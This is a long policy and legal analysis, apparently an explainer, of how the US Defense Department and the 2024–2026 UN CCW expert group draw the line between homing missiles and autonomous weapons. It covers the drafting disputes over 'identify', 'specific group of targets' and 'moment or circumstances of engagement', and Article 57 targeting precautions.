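The United States has also explained its view to the UN expert group. It set out scenarios in a 2019 working paper (WP.5) and discussed homing munitions in paragraph 20 of a 2025 working paper (WP.6). Sari quotes the 2025 paper on operators who expect the missile to lock on to the intended target. Expecting is a higher standard than intending, because an officer with a very poor chance of hitting a particular ship can still intend to hit it but cannot reasonably expect to.

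### One named ship among many

Suppose the officer has orders to sink a particular warship, and other ships in the strait look much like it. If the officer's radar is tracking the warship and the missile receives updates on its position, "semi-autonomous" is a fair description, because the position is fresh and the missile has only a small area to search. But if the officer knows only that the warship is somewhere in the strait, the missile has to search for it using a stored description.

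Read literally, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon can still include this missile. The officer has selected an individual target, the missile is intended to attack only that ship, and the definition allows the weapon to identify targets. The clause on homing missiles suggests the opposite, since no tactic can keep the similar ships out of the search area. However, the department lists missiles that meet this clause as examples of semi-autonomous weapons, so a missile that doesn't meet it may still fit the general definition.

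The officer's choice may then determine little about which ship the missile attacks, as a simple calculation shows. Assume that the missile meets the ships one at a time in random order and attacks the first one that scores high enough. Assume also that it accepts the named warship 95% of the time and wrongly accepts each similar ship 10% of the time.

| Similar ships in the search area | Hits the named ship | Hits another ship | Attacks nothing |
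|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 4 | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| 10 | 59% | 39% | 2% |
| 40 | 23% | 77% | under 1% |

The officer's order and intention are the same in every row. If there are no similar ships, the officer can expect to hit the named one. If there are forty, the officer has in effect ordered an attack on something that looks like the named ship. The weapon is then using a target profile, even though the profile was written with one ship in mind.

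A stricter threshold would help. If the missile accepted the named ship only 80% of the time and each of forty similar ships 1% of the time, it would hit the named ship about 66% of the time, hit another ship 21% of the time and attack nothing 13% of the time. So the engineers who set the threshold can have as much influence on which ship is hit as the officer who names the target. Real ships are easier to tell apart in some conditions than in others, and nobody outside the programme knows the true rates for any modern missile.

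The case also exposes a weakness in Gubrud's position. A missile that is better at recognising ships does more of the identification itself, which Gubrud finds more worrying, but it is also more likely to hit the ship the officer chose and not a ferry. His proposed remedy avoids this problem for weapons that keep a link to their operator. He would require an accountable operator to make any decision about whether sensor data represent the selected target, and would keep an encrypted record of that decision. In the strait, the missile would send back a picture and wait for the officer to confirm the ship. If jamming prevented this, the missile would have to break off the attack.

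### A flotilla as one target

The phrase "specific target groups" in the 2023 definition raises a separate difficulty, because an operator can select a group without selecting any member of it. An officer can choose a particular flotilla of six warships and leave the missile to attack one of them, and the missile still counts as semi-autonomous even though no person picked the ship it hits.

Work classes the CBU-105, an American bomb used in Iraq in 2003, as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the group of vehicles it attacks. The bomb glides to the group and releases 40 small sensor-fuzed munitions over an area of up to about 1,500 by 500 feet, or seven hectares. These munitions use sensor-determined targeting, so the American category of semi-autonomous weapons is wider than the category of weapons that attack a signal selected by a person.

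There is a reasonable case for treating a group as one target. If all six ships in the flotilla are enemy warships and no other ship is near, it makes little moral difference which one the missile hits, and the officer has judged them all. This depends on the group staying together and separate from everything else. While the missile is in flight, a tank column may enter a village, or a hospital ship may join the flotilla. The definition requires a "discrete group" but gives no rule for whether an object that joins later belongs to it. If the missile treats anything inside a boundary as a member, the officer has chosen an area rather than a group.

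The 2023 definition closes one gap that Gubrud identified, because a weapon no longer counts as semi-autonomous if a commander selects its targets by type alone. It doesn't settle whether a weapon that searches for one named ship is semi-autonomous, or how far apart the members of a group of targets may be.

### What the review would add

Semi-autonomous weapons must still go through realistic testing and a legal review, and their operators must be trained. Their design must also allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Since 2023 the department has also had to document any finding that a weapon needs no senior review, which Scharre compares to adding a checkbox to the purchasing process.

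But in the senior review, the three officials must verify, before formal development of an autonomous weapon, that its design and intended use take account of risks to objects that are not targets. These officials don't have to verify this for a semi-autonomous weapon. The exemption is sensible for a missile that locks on before launch. If the missile has to search a crowded strait for its named ship, the exemption is in that respect a loophole, because it removes a check on a risk that the search creates.

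Outsiders know little about the review, so it is unclear how much protection is lost. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons with reporters, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, in a provision listed in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. But a missile that the department classes as semi-autonomous never needs a waiver.

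The department could narrow the loophole without calling every homing missile autonomous. It could turn the expectation in its 2025 paper into a requirement, so that a missile counts as semi-autonomous only if testers have shown that it will probably find the selected target in the traffic where crews will use it. A missile might meet that requirement for empty ocean but would need senior review before a navy sent it into a busy strait.

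## How have states at the UN tried to exclude these weapons from their definition?

The Pentagon exempts homing missiles from its senior review by classifying them as semi-autonomous. Many governments in the UN expert group wanted a definition with a similar exemption, so that it would cover the Harpy but not a missile fired at one chosen ship. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, and adopts a text only if no member objects. From 2024 to 2026 it drafted elements of a possible agreement, starting with a working definition it calls a "characterization". By September 2026 delegations broadly accepted that a weapon falls outside this definition if the people behind an attack determine its specific target. They disagreed over whether those people must also determine when, or in what circumstances, the weapon strikes.

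### "Identify", "select" and "engage"

The group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, reissued the draft "rolling text" as the talks went on. A version from early 2025 covered systems that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. The next full version, dated 12 May 2025, dropped "identify" (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2025). Delegations argued about the word at the September session, and In den Bosch issued a revised definition partway through the week (Varella, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, 2025). He restored "identify" in December.

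A single verb can change which weapons the definition covers, because it covers only those that perform every listed task without a person. Each added task gives a government another chance to argue that a person performed one of them. A government that owns the Harpy, for example, could say that the people who loaded its library of radar signatures had already identified the target.

The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), blocked that argument. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A new sub-paragraph A adds that a system remains within the definition even if an operator has set "the parameters of the target(s)". According to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, In den Bosch explained both changes at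 an online consultation on 28 January 2026 to observers, who include campaign groups and states outside the treaty. Norway later said accepting "identify" as a required task was a big concession, which it could live with because of sub-paragraph A.

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari argues for dropping "identify" from the definition and using "select and engage", with selection understood to include identification. He reasons that people and machines share the work of identification even in a truly autonomous weapon, so no definition can assign the whole task to one or the other. Under his wording, a minor human contribution to one task would not exclude a weapon from the definition. His solution is neater, but the 2026 drafts kept all three verbs.

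Sub-paragraph A created the opposite problem, because the new sentence, read broadly, could bring ordinary homing missiles into the definition. The officer in the strait also sets parameters when the ship's computer loads the warship's position and speed into the missile. The group discussed the draft at its session of 2–6 March 2026 (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*), and In den Bosch suggested an exclusion clause that month. Brazil later explained that the clause was meant to exclude fire-and-forget weapons, which armed forces have long had.

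Under the March wording, which Pakistan recalled in August, a system fell outside the definition when the personnel "planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" chose the specific target or targets. The version of 5 June replaced "chooses" with "determines" and "targets" with "group of targets". It also rewrote the sentence on parameters so that a system stayed in the definition even if people had determined, through its design, programming or some other way, "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The two sentences together became paragraph 25(a) of the draft final report, which the UN circulated on 7 July.

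| Date | Change to the draft |
|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | The Chair drops "identify" |
| 18 December 2025 | The Chair restores "identify" and adds that setting a target's parameters does not take a system out |
| March 2026 | The Chair suggests leaving out systems whose specific target or targets the personnel choose |
| 5 June 2026 | The exclusion now covers a "specific target or group of targets" that the personnel determine |
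| 11 August 2026 | The Chair suggests "specific group of targets" |
| 31 August 2026 | The Chair proposes adding "and the moment of engagement" |

### What counts as one group of targets?

The word "group" in the June draft could have negated the sentence before it. When delegates met for their last session on 31 August, Pakistan explained that armed forces often define a group of targets by its characteristics, such as all tanks of a certain model. If the draft's wording covers such a group, a commander could send a munition to hunt those tanks over a wide area for a long time, and the munition would fall outside the definition. Pakistan considered that kind of weapon the main reason for the talks.

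The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had the same concern. In a working paper that month, the ICRC (2026) had insisted that states must not weaken the characterization or reduce its scope. On 31 August its delegate proposed the phrase "group of specific targets", to make clear that people must have determined each object in the group. Switzerland, Austria, Bangladesh and others also preferred this word order.

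In den Bosch had deliberately reversed the order of the words. He argued that if people must determine each member of a group individually, the word "group" adds nothing and the clause could just refer to targets. Japan agreed that the word would be superfluous. Mexico had no objection to that and proposed deleting the reference to a group, which would have brought back something close to the March wording.

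Norway changed its mind after talking to the Chair. The next morning, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September, its delegate gave two examples of weapons the clause would exclude: one sent against a single enemy vehicle with a known licence plate, and one sent against a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road, even though nobody had singled out the individual tanks. But if the operator had named three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield, the weapon would stay within the definition, because they don't form a group in space and time.

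The last example is odd because a person has chosen each of the three combatants, while no one has chosen each tank in the convoy. Norway's reading makes some sense if the aim is to limit how much a weapon searches between targets, but it fits poorly with a clause about who determines the target.

The convoy example also makes the UN exclusion cover more than weapons that attack a signal selected by a person, just as American policy on "specific target groups" does.

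### Target, moment or circumstances?

On the morning of 31 August, Brazil raised a larger problem with loitering munitions that people direct at one specific target, according to an unchecked UN transcript made by speech-recognition software. Such a weapon might search for hours or even days, so conditions could change between launch and strike. A fire-and-forget missile operates for a much shorter time, so its operators have a better idea of what will surround the target. Yet the June clause treated the two alike. Brazil wanted the clause to require personnel to determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement" as well, and was especially concerned about weapons for use against people.

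At 30 knots, the warship in the strait can travel 9.3 km in ten minutes and about 333 km in six hours if nothing is in its way, so the area it could be in is roughly 1,300 times as large after six hours. The officer has named the same ship in both cases, and the June clause would exclude both weapons. Ireland said more generally that an operator's assessment of the target gets worse the longer and farther the weapon operates.

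That afternoon the Chair, In den Bosch, offered a shorter addition, "and the moment of engagement". He was thinking of systems that lie dormant for a long time after people have set their targets. But nobody fixes the exact moment of impact when a weapon attacks a human-selected signal, so his phrase would have put all such weapons back into the definition, including the missiles that the clause was meant to exempt.

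In the United Nations (2026) transcript of the afternoon session, Singapore objected that nobody can specify at launch exactly when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target, and India said the same of cruise missiles. Turkey explained that the phrase would require personnel to determine both the target and the moment of the strike, so any weapon that times its own strike on a target chosen by a person would not meet this requirement. Pakistan read the phrase the same way but welcomed it, and offered to drop its objection to the wording on groups if the Chair confirmed that both conditions had to be met.

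Belgium, by contrast, feared that adding a reference to a moment, timing or circumstances might take autonomous weapons out of the definition once a person had set these in advance. Nigeria also thought the Chair's phrase could broaden the exclusion. That reading is hard to square with the grammar, because a clause that requires two things of the personnel cannot exclude more weapons than a clause that requires only one of them. Belgium may have been worried about how governments would use the phrase. Bangladesh expressed that concern more precisely when it said that a commander could set a broad period, claim to have determined the moment, and leave the timing of the strike within that period to the weapon.

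China objected that the phrase about the moment of engagement would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. It said that since the First World War armed forces have used weapons that the target sets off, and that their operators cannot know the moment of engagement beforehand. China wanted the phrase deleted unless it was changed to say that states "may" take the moment into account, depending on the operational context. The United Kingdom also gave mines as an example. But nobody picks the ship that sets off an ordinary naval mine, so the mine already fails the condition about the specific target, and a further condition about the moment cannot change whether the definition covers it. China's argument is stronger for a mine programmed with the sound of one named ship, and stronger still for torpedoes and missiles.

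The United Kingdom proposed "circumstances of engagement" instead. It thought the conditions in which the weapon would be working by itself mattered and the exact moment of impact was irrelevant. Brazil agreed that circumstances had always been the more important half of its proposal. France, Germany, Canada, Denmark, Greece and South Africa supported the change or leaned towards it.

The United States found "circumstances" hard to understand and suggested "the timing of the attack" instead. In its view, "attack" already implies some limit in time, whereas "engagement" doesn't, and "timing" need not mean an exact moment. Planners would only need to be actively considering the period in which the weapon might strike. Japan preferred this version because timing is easier for people to determine than circumstances. The American phrase would exempt a homing missile that flies for several minutes,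 but it sets no numerical limit, so a government could argue that it also exempts a weapon that searches all day.

Singapore had a more basic objection to the British wording. Its delegate said on 1 September that nobody can "determine" the weather or what an enemy does, and that an operator can only expect certain circumstances. Singapore proposed that personnel should "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack", and South Korea supported this. Brazil immediately rejected the proposal, arguing that it would still let a government exclude a weapon merely because someone had named a target, even if the operators could not foresee the conditions of the attack. Brazil added that some other speeches had confirmed that certain states read the exclusion this way.

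Requiring an officer to "determine" the circumstances is too strict, since the officer controls neither the weather nor the ferries. But "take into account" is too weak, because an officer could think about the traffic in the strait for a minute, conclude that it is unknowable, and fire. A requirement that personnel can reasonably foresee the circumstances would lie between the two, though no delegation proposed it in those words. It would also resemble the American explanation of homing missiles in 2025, which relies on what operators expect the missile to do.

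Israel thought all of this missed the main question, which was who determines the target. It wanted the Chair's addition removed and said that "circumstances" would need a qualifier or it would be too broad. In its view, if personnel have determined the target, the moment of impact merely carries out their judgement. This argument is persuasive for a missile that is already following a ship at launch, but it assumes that the weapon does carry out the judgement. A missile that has to search for its ship hours later may find another one, partly because of the time that has passed.

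### Should the definition leave anything out?

Norway doubted that the group needed an exclusion. Its delegate said on 31 August that the definition only marks out which weapons the group is considering and does not ban any of them. In Norway's view, the definition could safely include homing missiles and guns such as Phalanx, since they raise few concerns about human control and later rules could regulate them lightly. Norway also thought it would be easier to narrow a broad definition during negotiations than to widen a narrow one.

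The measures in the December draft give some support to this view. Under them, governments would limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and ensure that a weapon can be switched off in time or can disable or destroy itself. A missile that flies for five minutes towards a small patch of sea already meets much of this. However, China warned that too broad a scope would hold back future technologies, and India warned that it would distract the group from the weapons it most needed to regulate. Governments with thousands of homing missiles also have a reason to keep them out of a text that might become a treaty.

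Singapore, India and Japan gave a different reason for keeping time out of the definition in paragraph 25. They said the draft's later paragraphs already dealt with duration and area. But those paragraphs apply only to weapons that meet the definition. If the exclusion clause covers a munition that searches for one named vehicle for two days, the draft's limits on duration don't apply to it. France pointed out that excluded weapons remain subject to the ordinary law of war. They still wouldn't be subject to anything the new text added to that law.

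### What the group adopted

After the formal debate, delegations took the paragraph into informal talks. According to the UN transcript, In den Bosch presented a revised draft of the whole report on the morning of 3 September but asked them not to discuss paragraph 25 yet because it might still change.

He returned to it on the last day, 4 September. Before the adoption, he read into the record how the group understood the paragraph, according to the United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, not on its intended purpose or primary function, which ruled out a Chinese proposal to cover only systems designed primarily to kill people. A "specific group of targets" means a group that personnel have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon sent against a category or class of targets, within which the system works out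 what to attack, stays within the definition.

This met the main concern of Pakistan and the ICRC, although only as a statement by the Chair. The group adopted its report, listed by UNODA (2026) as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus that night. In den Bosch quoted only phrases from the paragraph in his explanation, and none of them concerned time or circumstances. His statement therefore confirms that the exclusion for a specific target or specific group survived, but not how the dispute over the rest of the clause ended.

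### Three weapons under the clause

The disputed words do not affect whether the UN definition covers the Harpy, but they matter a good deal for the other two weapons. In the table, "inside" means that the weapon counts as autonomous under that definition.

| Weapon | If people need determine only the target | If they must also determine the moment | If they must also determine the circumstances |
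|---|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a selected radar return | Outside | Inside | Outside, if the officer knows what is near the ship |
| Missile sent to search for a named ship | Outside | Inside | Probably inside, if the search is long or the area crowded |
| Harpy sent to search an area | Inside | Inside | Inside |

An officer who selects a return has determined a specific target, so the missile is outside the definition if the exclusion requires nothing more. A missile that locks on before launch may not need the exclusion at all, because it selects nothing itself. The exclusion matters more for a missile that locks on after launch. If the exclusion also depended on the circumstances, it would cover a missile fired over a clear sea with a recent target position, but perhaps not one fired into a busy strait with an old position. This condition would roughly match the risk, but two navies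 could easily disagree about whether a particular shot met it.

If only the target counts, a missile sent to hit one named ship is outside the definition, even though it has to search for the ship. It is the equivalent at sea of Norway's vehicle with a known licence plate. The Chair's explanation does not change this, because one named ship is not a category. Yet in the earlier example with forty similar ships, such a missile hit the named one less than a quarter of the time. A clause based only on the target therefore leaves the same gap as the American definition, and Brazil's addition was the only proposal in the debate clearly meant to close it.

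People have determined the characteristics of the Harpy's targets by loading a library, but the draft expressly says this is not enough to exclude a weapon from the definition. Nobody has determined which radar the Harpy will attack. However, if the crew has identified one air-defence battery with four radars and sends the Harpy against that battery alone, the attack might fall outside the definition even though the weapon selects the radar, because the battery is arguably a particular formation.

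The same Harpy could then fall inside the definition in one attack and outside it in the next, because the definition describes what a system can do but the exclusion depends on what people did before the attack. This is workable for rules about the use of weapons, because a commander knows how the crew chose the target. It is awkward for rules about design and testing, which apply before anyone has chosen a target. A government developing a missile that can both follow a designated ship and search for ships by itself would have to assume that the definition covers the missile, or promise never to use the search mode.

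### The November conference

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the September report did not reflect all the progress of the previous three years but was enough of a basis for negotiating a treaty. Brazil had spoken for nearly 40 states that wanted to negotiate an instrument based on the draft, and the African states in the existing treaty had taken a similar position. Turkey joined the consensus on the report but insisted that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument.

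The treaty's members took up the question at their review conference in Geneva in November. They reached only a minimal consensus and could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding text (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). It is therefore still undecided whether the group's definition will become part of a treaty.

The definition could also change, because paragraph 25(c) of the draft says that the characterization does not prejudge any future understanding and that states may later modify it or include or exclude certain types of system. Later talks could therefore return to Brazil's point about time and circumstances. How much the definition matters will be clearer once governments decide on the legal force of any future text. Under a voluntary text, each government would in practice decide for itself whether its missile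 has a "specific target", but under a treaty other governments could dispute that decision. They would then need to know whether a named ship counts as a specific target when the missile still has to find it.

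## Does selecting the signal satisfy the law on choosing targets?

The existing law of war applies to missiles fired at one chosen ship even if a future treaty leaves them out. It requires an officer who selects a radar return to also check what is producing it, weigh the likely harm to civilians, and stop the attack if it proves unlawful and can still be stopped. Because the missile follows the signal, these checks lose much of their value if the signal stops coming from the ship the officer checked.

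### What Article 57 requires

The duties come from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if they should expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They must cancel or suspend the attack once they can see that the target is civilian or protected, or that the harm would be excessive. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it.

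A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A warship normally qualifies whatever it is doing, but a civilian bus qualifies only while the enemy has a military use for it.

The law requires attackers to try to verify their targets, but it does not require them to succeed. According to Sari, one draft would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that they had identified military objectives, but the United Kingdom objected that this was unrealistically absolute. Governments settled on "everything feasible", meaning whatever is practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations. An officer who checks carefully and still sinks a ferry has therefore not necessarily broken the rule, while one who fires without checking may have broken it even if the ship turns out to be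 a warship.

Governments disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway's military manual sets the standard at more likely than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief and rules out mere speculation. Sari thinks no fixed threshold can work, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on what the attack would achieve and how much harm a mistake would do. The ICRC acknowledges in its online casebook that what these duties mean in practice is often still disputed.

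The Protocol does not bind every state or clearly cover every attack. In *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare*, Sassòli and Quintin (2014) list the United States, Israel, Turkey and Iran among the states outside it. They write that its rules on protecting civilians apply to attacks from the sea or air on targets on land, but that lawyers dispute how far they apply to naval warfare. Article 57 plainly covers a member state's drone attack on a lorry, but the officer in the strait may have to rely on customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. This may make little practical difference, since an ICRC study of customary law found substantially identical rules.

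### Sari's four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four steps, which different people may carry out at different times. The officer in the strait first gathers information about the object from radar, radio and perhaps a patrol aircraft. The officer then assesses how reliable that information is, since a sighting may be old or an instrument faulty. The third step is legal characterization, the judgement that the object is a military objective that the officer may lawfully attack. The last step is individuation, confirming that the object the officer has judged is the one the weapon will strike.

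Attackers must identify individual targets because the duty concerns particular objects, not kinds of object. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Sari gives the example of mobile rocket launchers. Everyone may agree that launchers are military objectives, but that does not show whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van. International appeal judges reasoned similarly in the case of the Bosnian Serb commander Dragomir Milošević. They refused to accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful, and required a finding about the people targeted in each incident.

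Sari argues that a person who preselects the target can complete all four steps before launch. The officer has one particular ship to investigate, and the missile only has to reach it. The Harpy's crew can decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, and can set how closely an emission must match the library. But the crew has no particular radar to confirm, so individuation has to wait until the weapon finds one.

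| Part of verification | Missile fired at one selected ship | Harpy sent to search an area |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The officer and crew, before launch | Partly the weapon, which detects emissions in flight |
| Reliability assessment | The officer and crew, before launch | Partly the weapon, which compares emissions with its library |
| Legal characterization | The officer, before launch | People, before launch, for the whole category |
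| Individuation | The officer, before launch, provided the missile reaches that ship | The weapon, in flight |

Sari does not conclude that using the Harpy is unlawful. Article 57 imposes its duties on people, but in his view it does not stop them from delegating some steps to a machine that can perform them well enough. Other things being equal, people must perform a step themselves if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine.

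### The Red Cross view

The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people cannot delegate the legal judgement to them. Since an autonomous weapon selects and attacks its targets without further intervention, people must make that judgement before they activate it.

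When people activate a weapon that selects its own targets, they do not know what it will strike. The ICRC therefore says they must ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which the weapon operates, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. It considers this possible only under strict limits. The weapon should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, in places without civilians, and for a limited time.

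Sari thinks the ICRC separates technical from legal tasks too neatly, because a weapon that compares an emission with a library is already doing part of the verification. He also points out that the ICRC wants people to keep gathering information during an attack as far as feasible, but only the machine can do this when a weapon finds its own targets. His main objection is that nobody can verify an object they do not yet know about, so if people had to make every legal judgement before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

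The main objection, made by Sari, is slightly too broad. If three ships are in a closed area of sea and the officer has identified each as an enemy warship, then the officer has already verified whichever one the missile hits, without having to know in advance which it would be. The objection does hold wherever unknown objects may be present or arrive, and those are the places where armed forces most want a weapon that searches.

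This dispute hardly affects a missile that is already following the selected ship at launch. The ICRC excludes from its analysis weapons that are autonomous only in functions such as navigation or "locking on" to targets that someone has defined in advance. A missile that switches on its seeker among several ships is harder to classify, because locking on then involves picking one of them. Whoever fires it would do well to apply the ICRC's test anyway, and ask what else the seeker could find and whether hitting that would be lawful.

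### When the signal leaves the ship

Sari claims that the officer can finish verification before launch, which assumes that the missile will reach the ship the officer verified. With lock-on before launch, the crew can check this before firing, but with lock-on after launch, the officer can only predict it.

Suppose the officer is 99% sure that the ship is an enemy warship, but its last known position is ten minutes old. In the earlier example with light traffic, the seeker would pick another ship about 23% of the time. If the other ships are civilian, the chance that the missile hits an enemy warship is about 0.99 × 0.77, or 76%, even though the officer was almost certain of the ship's identity.

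Sari's own account of the law supports this qualification. He describes verification as a duty that continues until the weapon engages the target. For urgent targets, he says, military staff track the object between identification and attack to ensure that it is still the one they identified. He also cites the Norwegian manual, under which attackers who lose sight of a person must identify them again. By analogy, an officer whose radar lost the warship ten minutes ago should find it again before firing, if feasible.

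The officer also has to understand how the missile might stray. The ICRC says that if the enemy may use a smoke screen or interfere with satellite navigation, an attacker with an ordinary precision-guided weapon needs to know how it is guided to judge whether using it would be lawful. The same reasoning applies to chaff and crowded water. If the officer knows that the seeker cannot distinguish the warship from the ferries around it, the attack may also break the separate ban on indiscriminate attacks, which covers any weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective.

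### A vehicle at 60 km/h

A missile that stays on its target can still kill people whom the operator did not consider. Suppose an operator selects an armoured vehicle travelling at 60 km/h along an empty road, and the missile takes 40 seconds to arrive. In that time the vehicle travels about 670 metres, perhaps beyond the area the operator could see. The operator saw nobody near the vehicle when selecting it, but the people at risk are those near it when the missile hits.

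The operator can time the shot by predicting where the vehicle will be when the missile arrives. If a village begins 600 metres away and is 300 metres long, the vehicle will enter it after 36 seconds and leave it after 54. A missile fired now would hit the vehicle among the houses. If the operator waits 20 seconds, the missile will arrive after 60 seconds, when the vehicle should be 100 metres past the last house. But if the driver slows to 30 km/h in the village, the vehicle will still be 100 metres from the end of it when the missile hits. An operator could reasonably expect a driver to slow down there, so the operator has to allow for it.

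Selecting the vehicle settles only part of the proportionality assessment. The operator knows what the attack would destroy, and therefore roughly what military advantage it would offer. But the harm to civilians depends on where and when the missile hits, which the operator can only forecast.

Sari writes that nobody can assess proportionality without knowing the target's nature, function, location and immediate surroundings, so he argues that the Harpy's crew cannot complete the assessment at launch. His argument also applies partly to signals selected by a person, because an operator who selects a moving vehicle knows its nature and function at launch, but not where it will be at impact or what will surround it.

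The legal test for the operator is what was reasonably foreseeable at launch, not how many people died. But Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, explains that attackers cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must account for changes on the ground. In this example, the operator should examine all the road the vehicle could reach in 40 seconds. If the vehicle could leave the road and drive in any direction, the area to examine would be a circle of about 1.4 square kilometres.

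The target's legal status can also change during the flight. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only while it is used that way. If the soldiers get out and the driver turns for home, the missile may hit a civilian vehicle even though it followed the selected signal perfectly. A tank carries less of this risk because it remains a military objective when its crew gets out.

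### Does the law require a link?

Sari reports that in 1973 the drafters of the Protocol set separate obligations for people who launch an attack, because earlier observations might prove partly wrong and circumstances might have changed since the attack was planned. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack addresses the same problem.

An operator with a link to the missile can respond if a bus pulls up beside the vehicle, but only if the operator can see the scene. Suppose the operator needs eight seconds to notice the bus, decide and send the order. The vehicle travels about 130 metres in that time, so the stretch in which nobody can respond to a change shrinks from 670 metres to 130. An operator who redirects the missile to another vehicle has only seconds to verify the new target and check its surroundings.

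Article 57 does not require every weapon to have a link to its operator. Armies lawfully fire shells that nobody can recall, and the duty to cancel an attack extends only to what is feasible. But the article governs the choice of weapon too. The ICRC argues that the law may require an attacker to use a weapon that lets a person intervene, if using it is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. The attacker cannot excuse a failure to take precautions by saying that the chosen weapon made them impossible.

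The ICRC makes this argument about autonomous weapons, but the duty to choose among weapons applies to all of them. A navy that has missiles both with and without a link may therefore have to use the linked ones in a busy strait, though either kind might be lawful on an empty sea. If it has only missiles without a link, it may have to move closer, wait for the traffic to clear or hold fire. Military considerations also count, and a link doesn't protect anyone while the enemy is jamming it.

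For autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants a new treaty to require effective supervision and the ability to intervene or, where necessary, a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon. Sari would leave more to the circumstances. He argues that human involvement can slow an attack until most of its military advantage is gone, and that the law does not require that involvement when its drawbacks clearly outweigh the protection it provides. This argument is persuasive for a gun that has seconds to stop an incoming missile, but less persuasive for the operator in the example, who has already found the vehicle and would lose little by watching it for another 40 seconds.

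### People as data points

Some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC (2021) said that the loss of human control and judgement in the use of force raises ethical as well as humanitarian and legal concerns. In August 2026 the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. It also renewed a joint appeal with the UN for bans and restrictions, partly on moral grounds, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026).

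The moral argument rests on human dignity. Killing is so grave that someone should at least recognise the victim as a human being and judge that there is enough reason to kill that person. A weapon that fires because a patch of heat has the size and movement of a walking soldier does neither. It only checks whether sensor data meet a condition, and nobody has thought about this particular soldier. On this view, the attack wrongs the victim even if the victim is a lawful target and the weapon has made no error.

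Critics can reply that soldiers have always killed people they never saw. A gunner who shells a trench does not think about each person in it. Defenders of the argument can answer that the gunner has at least decided to use force against the people in that trench at that moment, but this weakens the requirement, because nobody would then have to recognise each victim. Critics can also say that the people at risk might prefer a machine if it made fewer mistakes. Defenders must either accept that respecting dignity could sometimes lead to more deaths or argue that machines will not be more accurate.

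The argument in this form does not apply to a drone pilot who watches a soldier on the screen, decides to kill that soldier and locks on, because a person has seen the victim and made the decision. But people can also treat others as data points and select a target without recognising a person. An operator might select a bright spot in a thermal picture, or the position of a mobile phone, and know almost nothing about the person there.

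The law requires more than a signal in such cases. Sari cites a 2006 Israeli Supreme Court ruling on the targeted killing of civilians whom the army accused of taking part in hostilities. The court required thoroughly verified information about each person's identity and activities. A phone's position does not show who is carrying it or what its owner has done.

A pilot who has seen the soldier clearly may still lose the chance to reconsider. The ICRC points out that a soldier can become a protected person within seconds by being wounded or surrendering. Recognising surrender requires understanding the context, and governments disagree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France take it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate.

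In the 11 seconds a drone takes to fly its last 300 metres, a soldier who hears it can drop a rifle and raise both hands. The pilot is then no longer allowed to kill the soldier, and must break off the attack on seeing the surrender. If the link has failed, the pilot cannot stop the drone, and it continues towards the soldier.

The same problem would be worse in policing. The ICRC warns that using autonomous weapons against people in police work would probably be incompatible with human rights law, which permits force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A police officer who launches a drone that nobody can recall at one armed person has chosen the target, but the person may put down the gun before the drone arrives.
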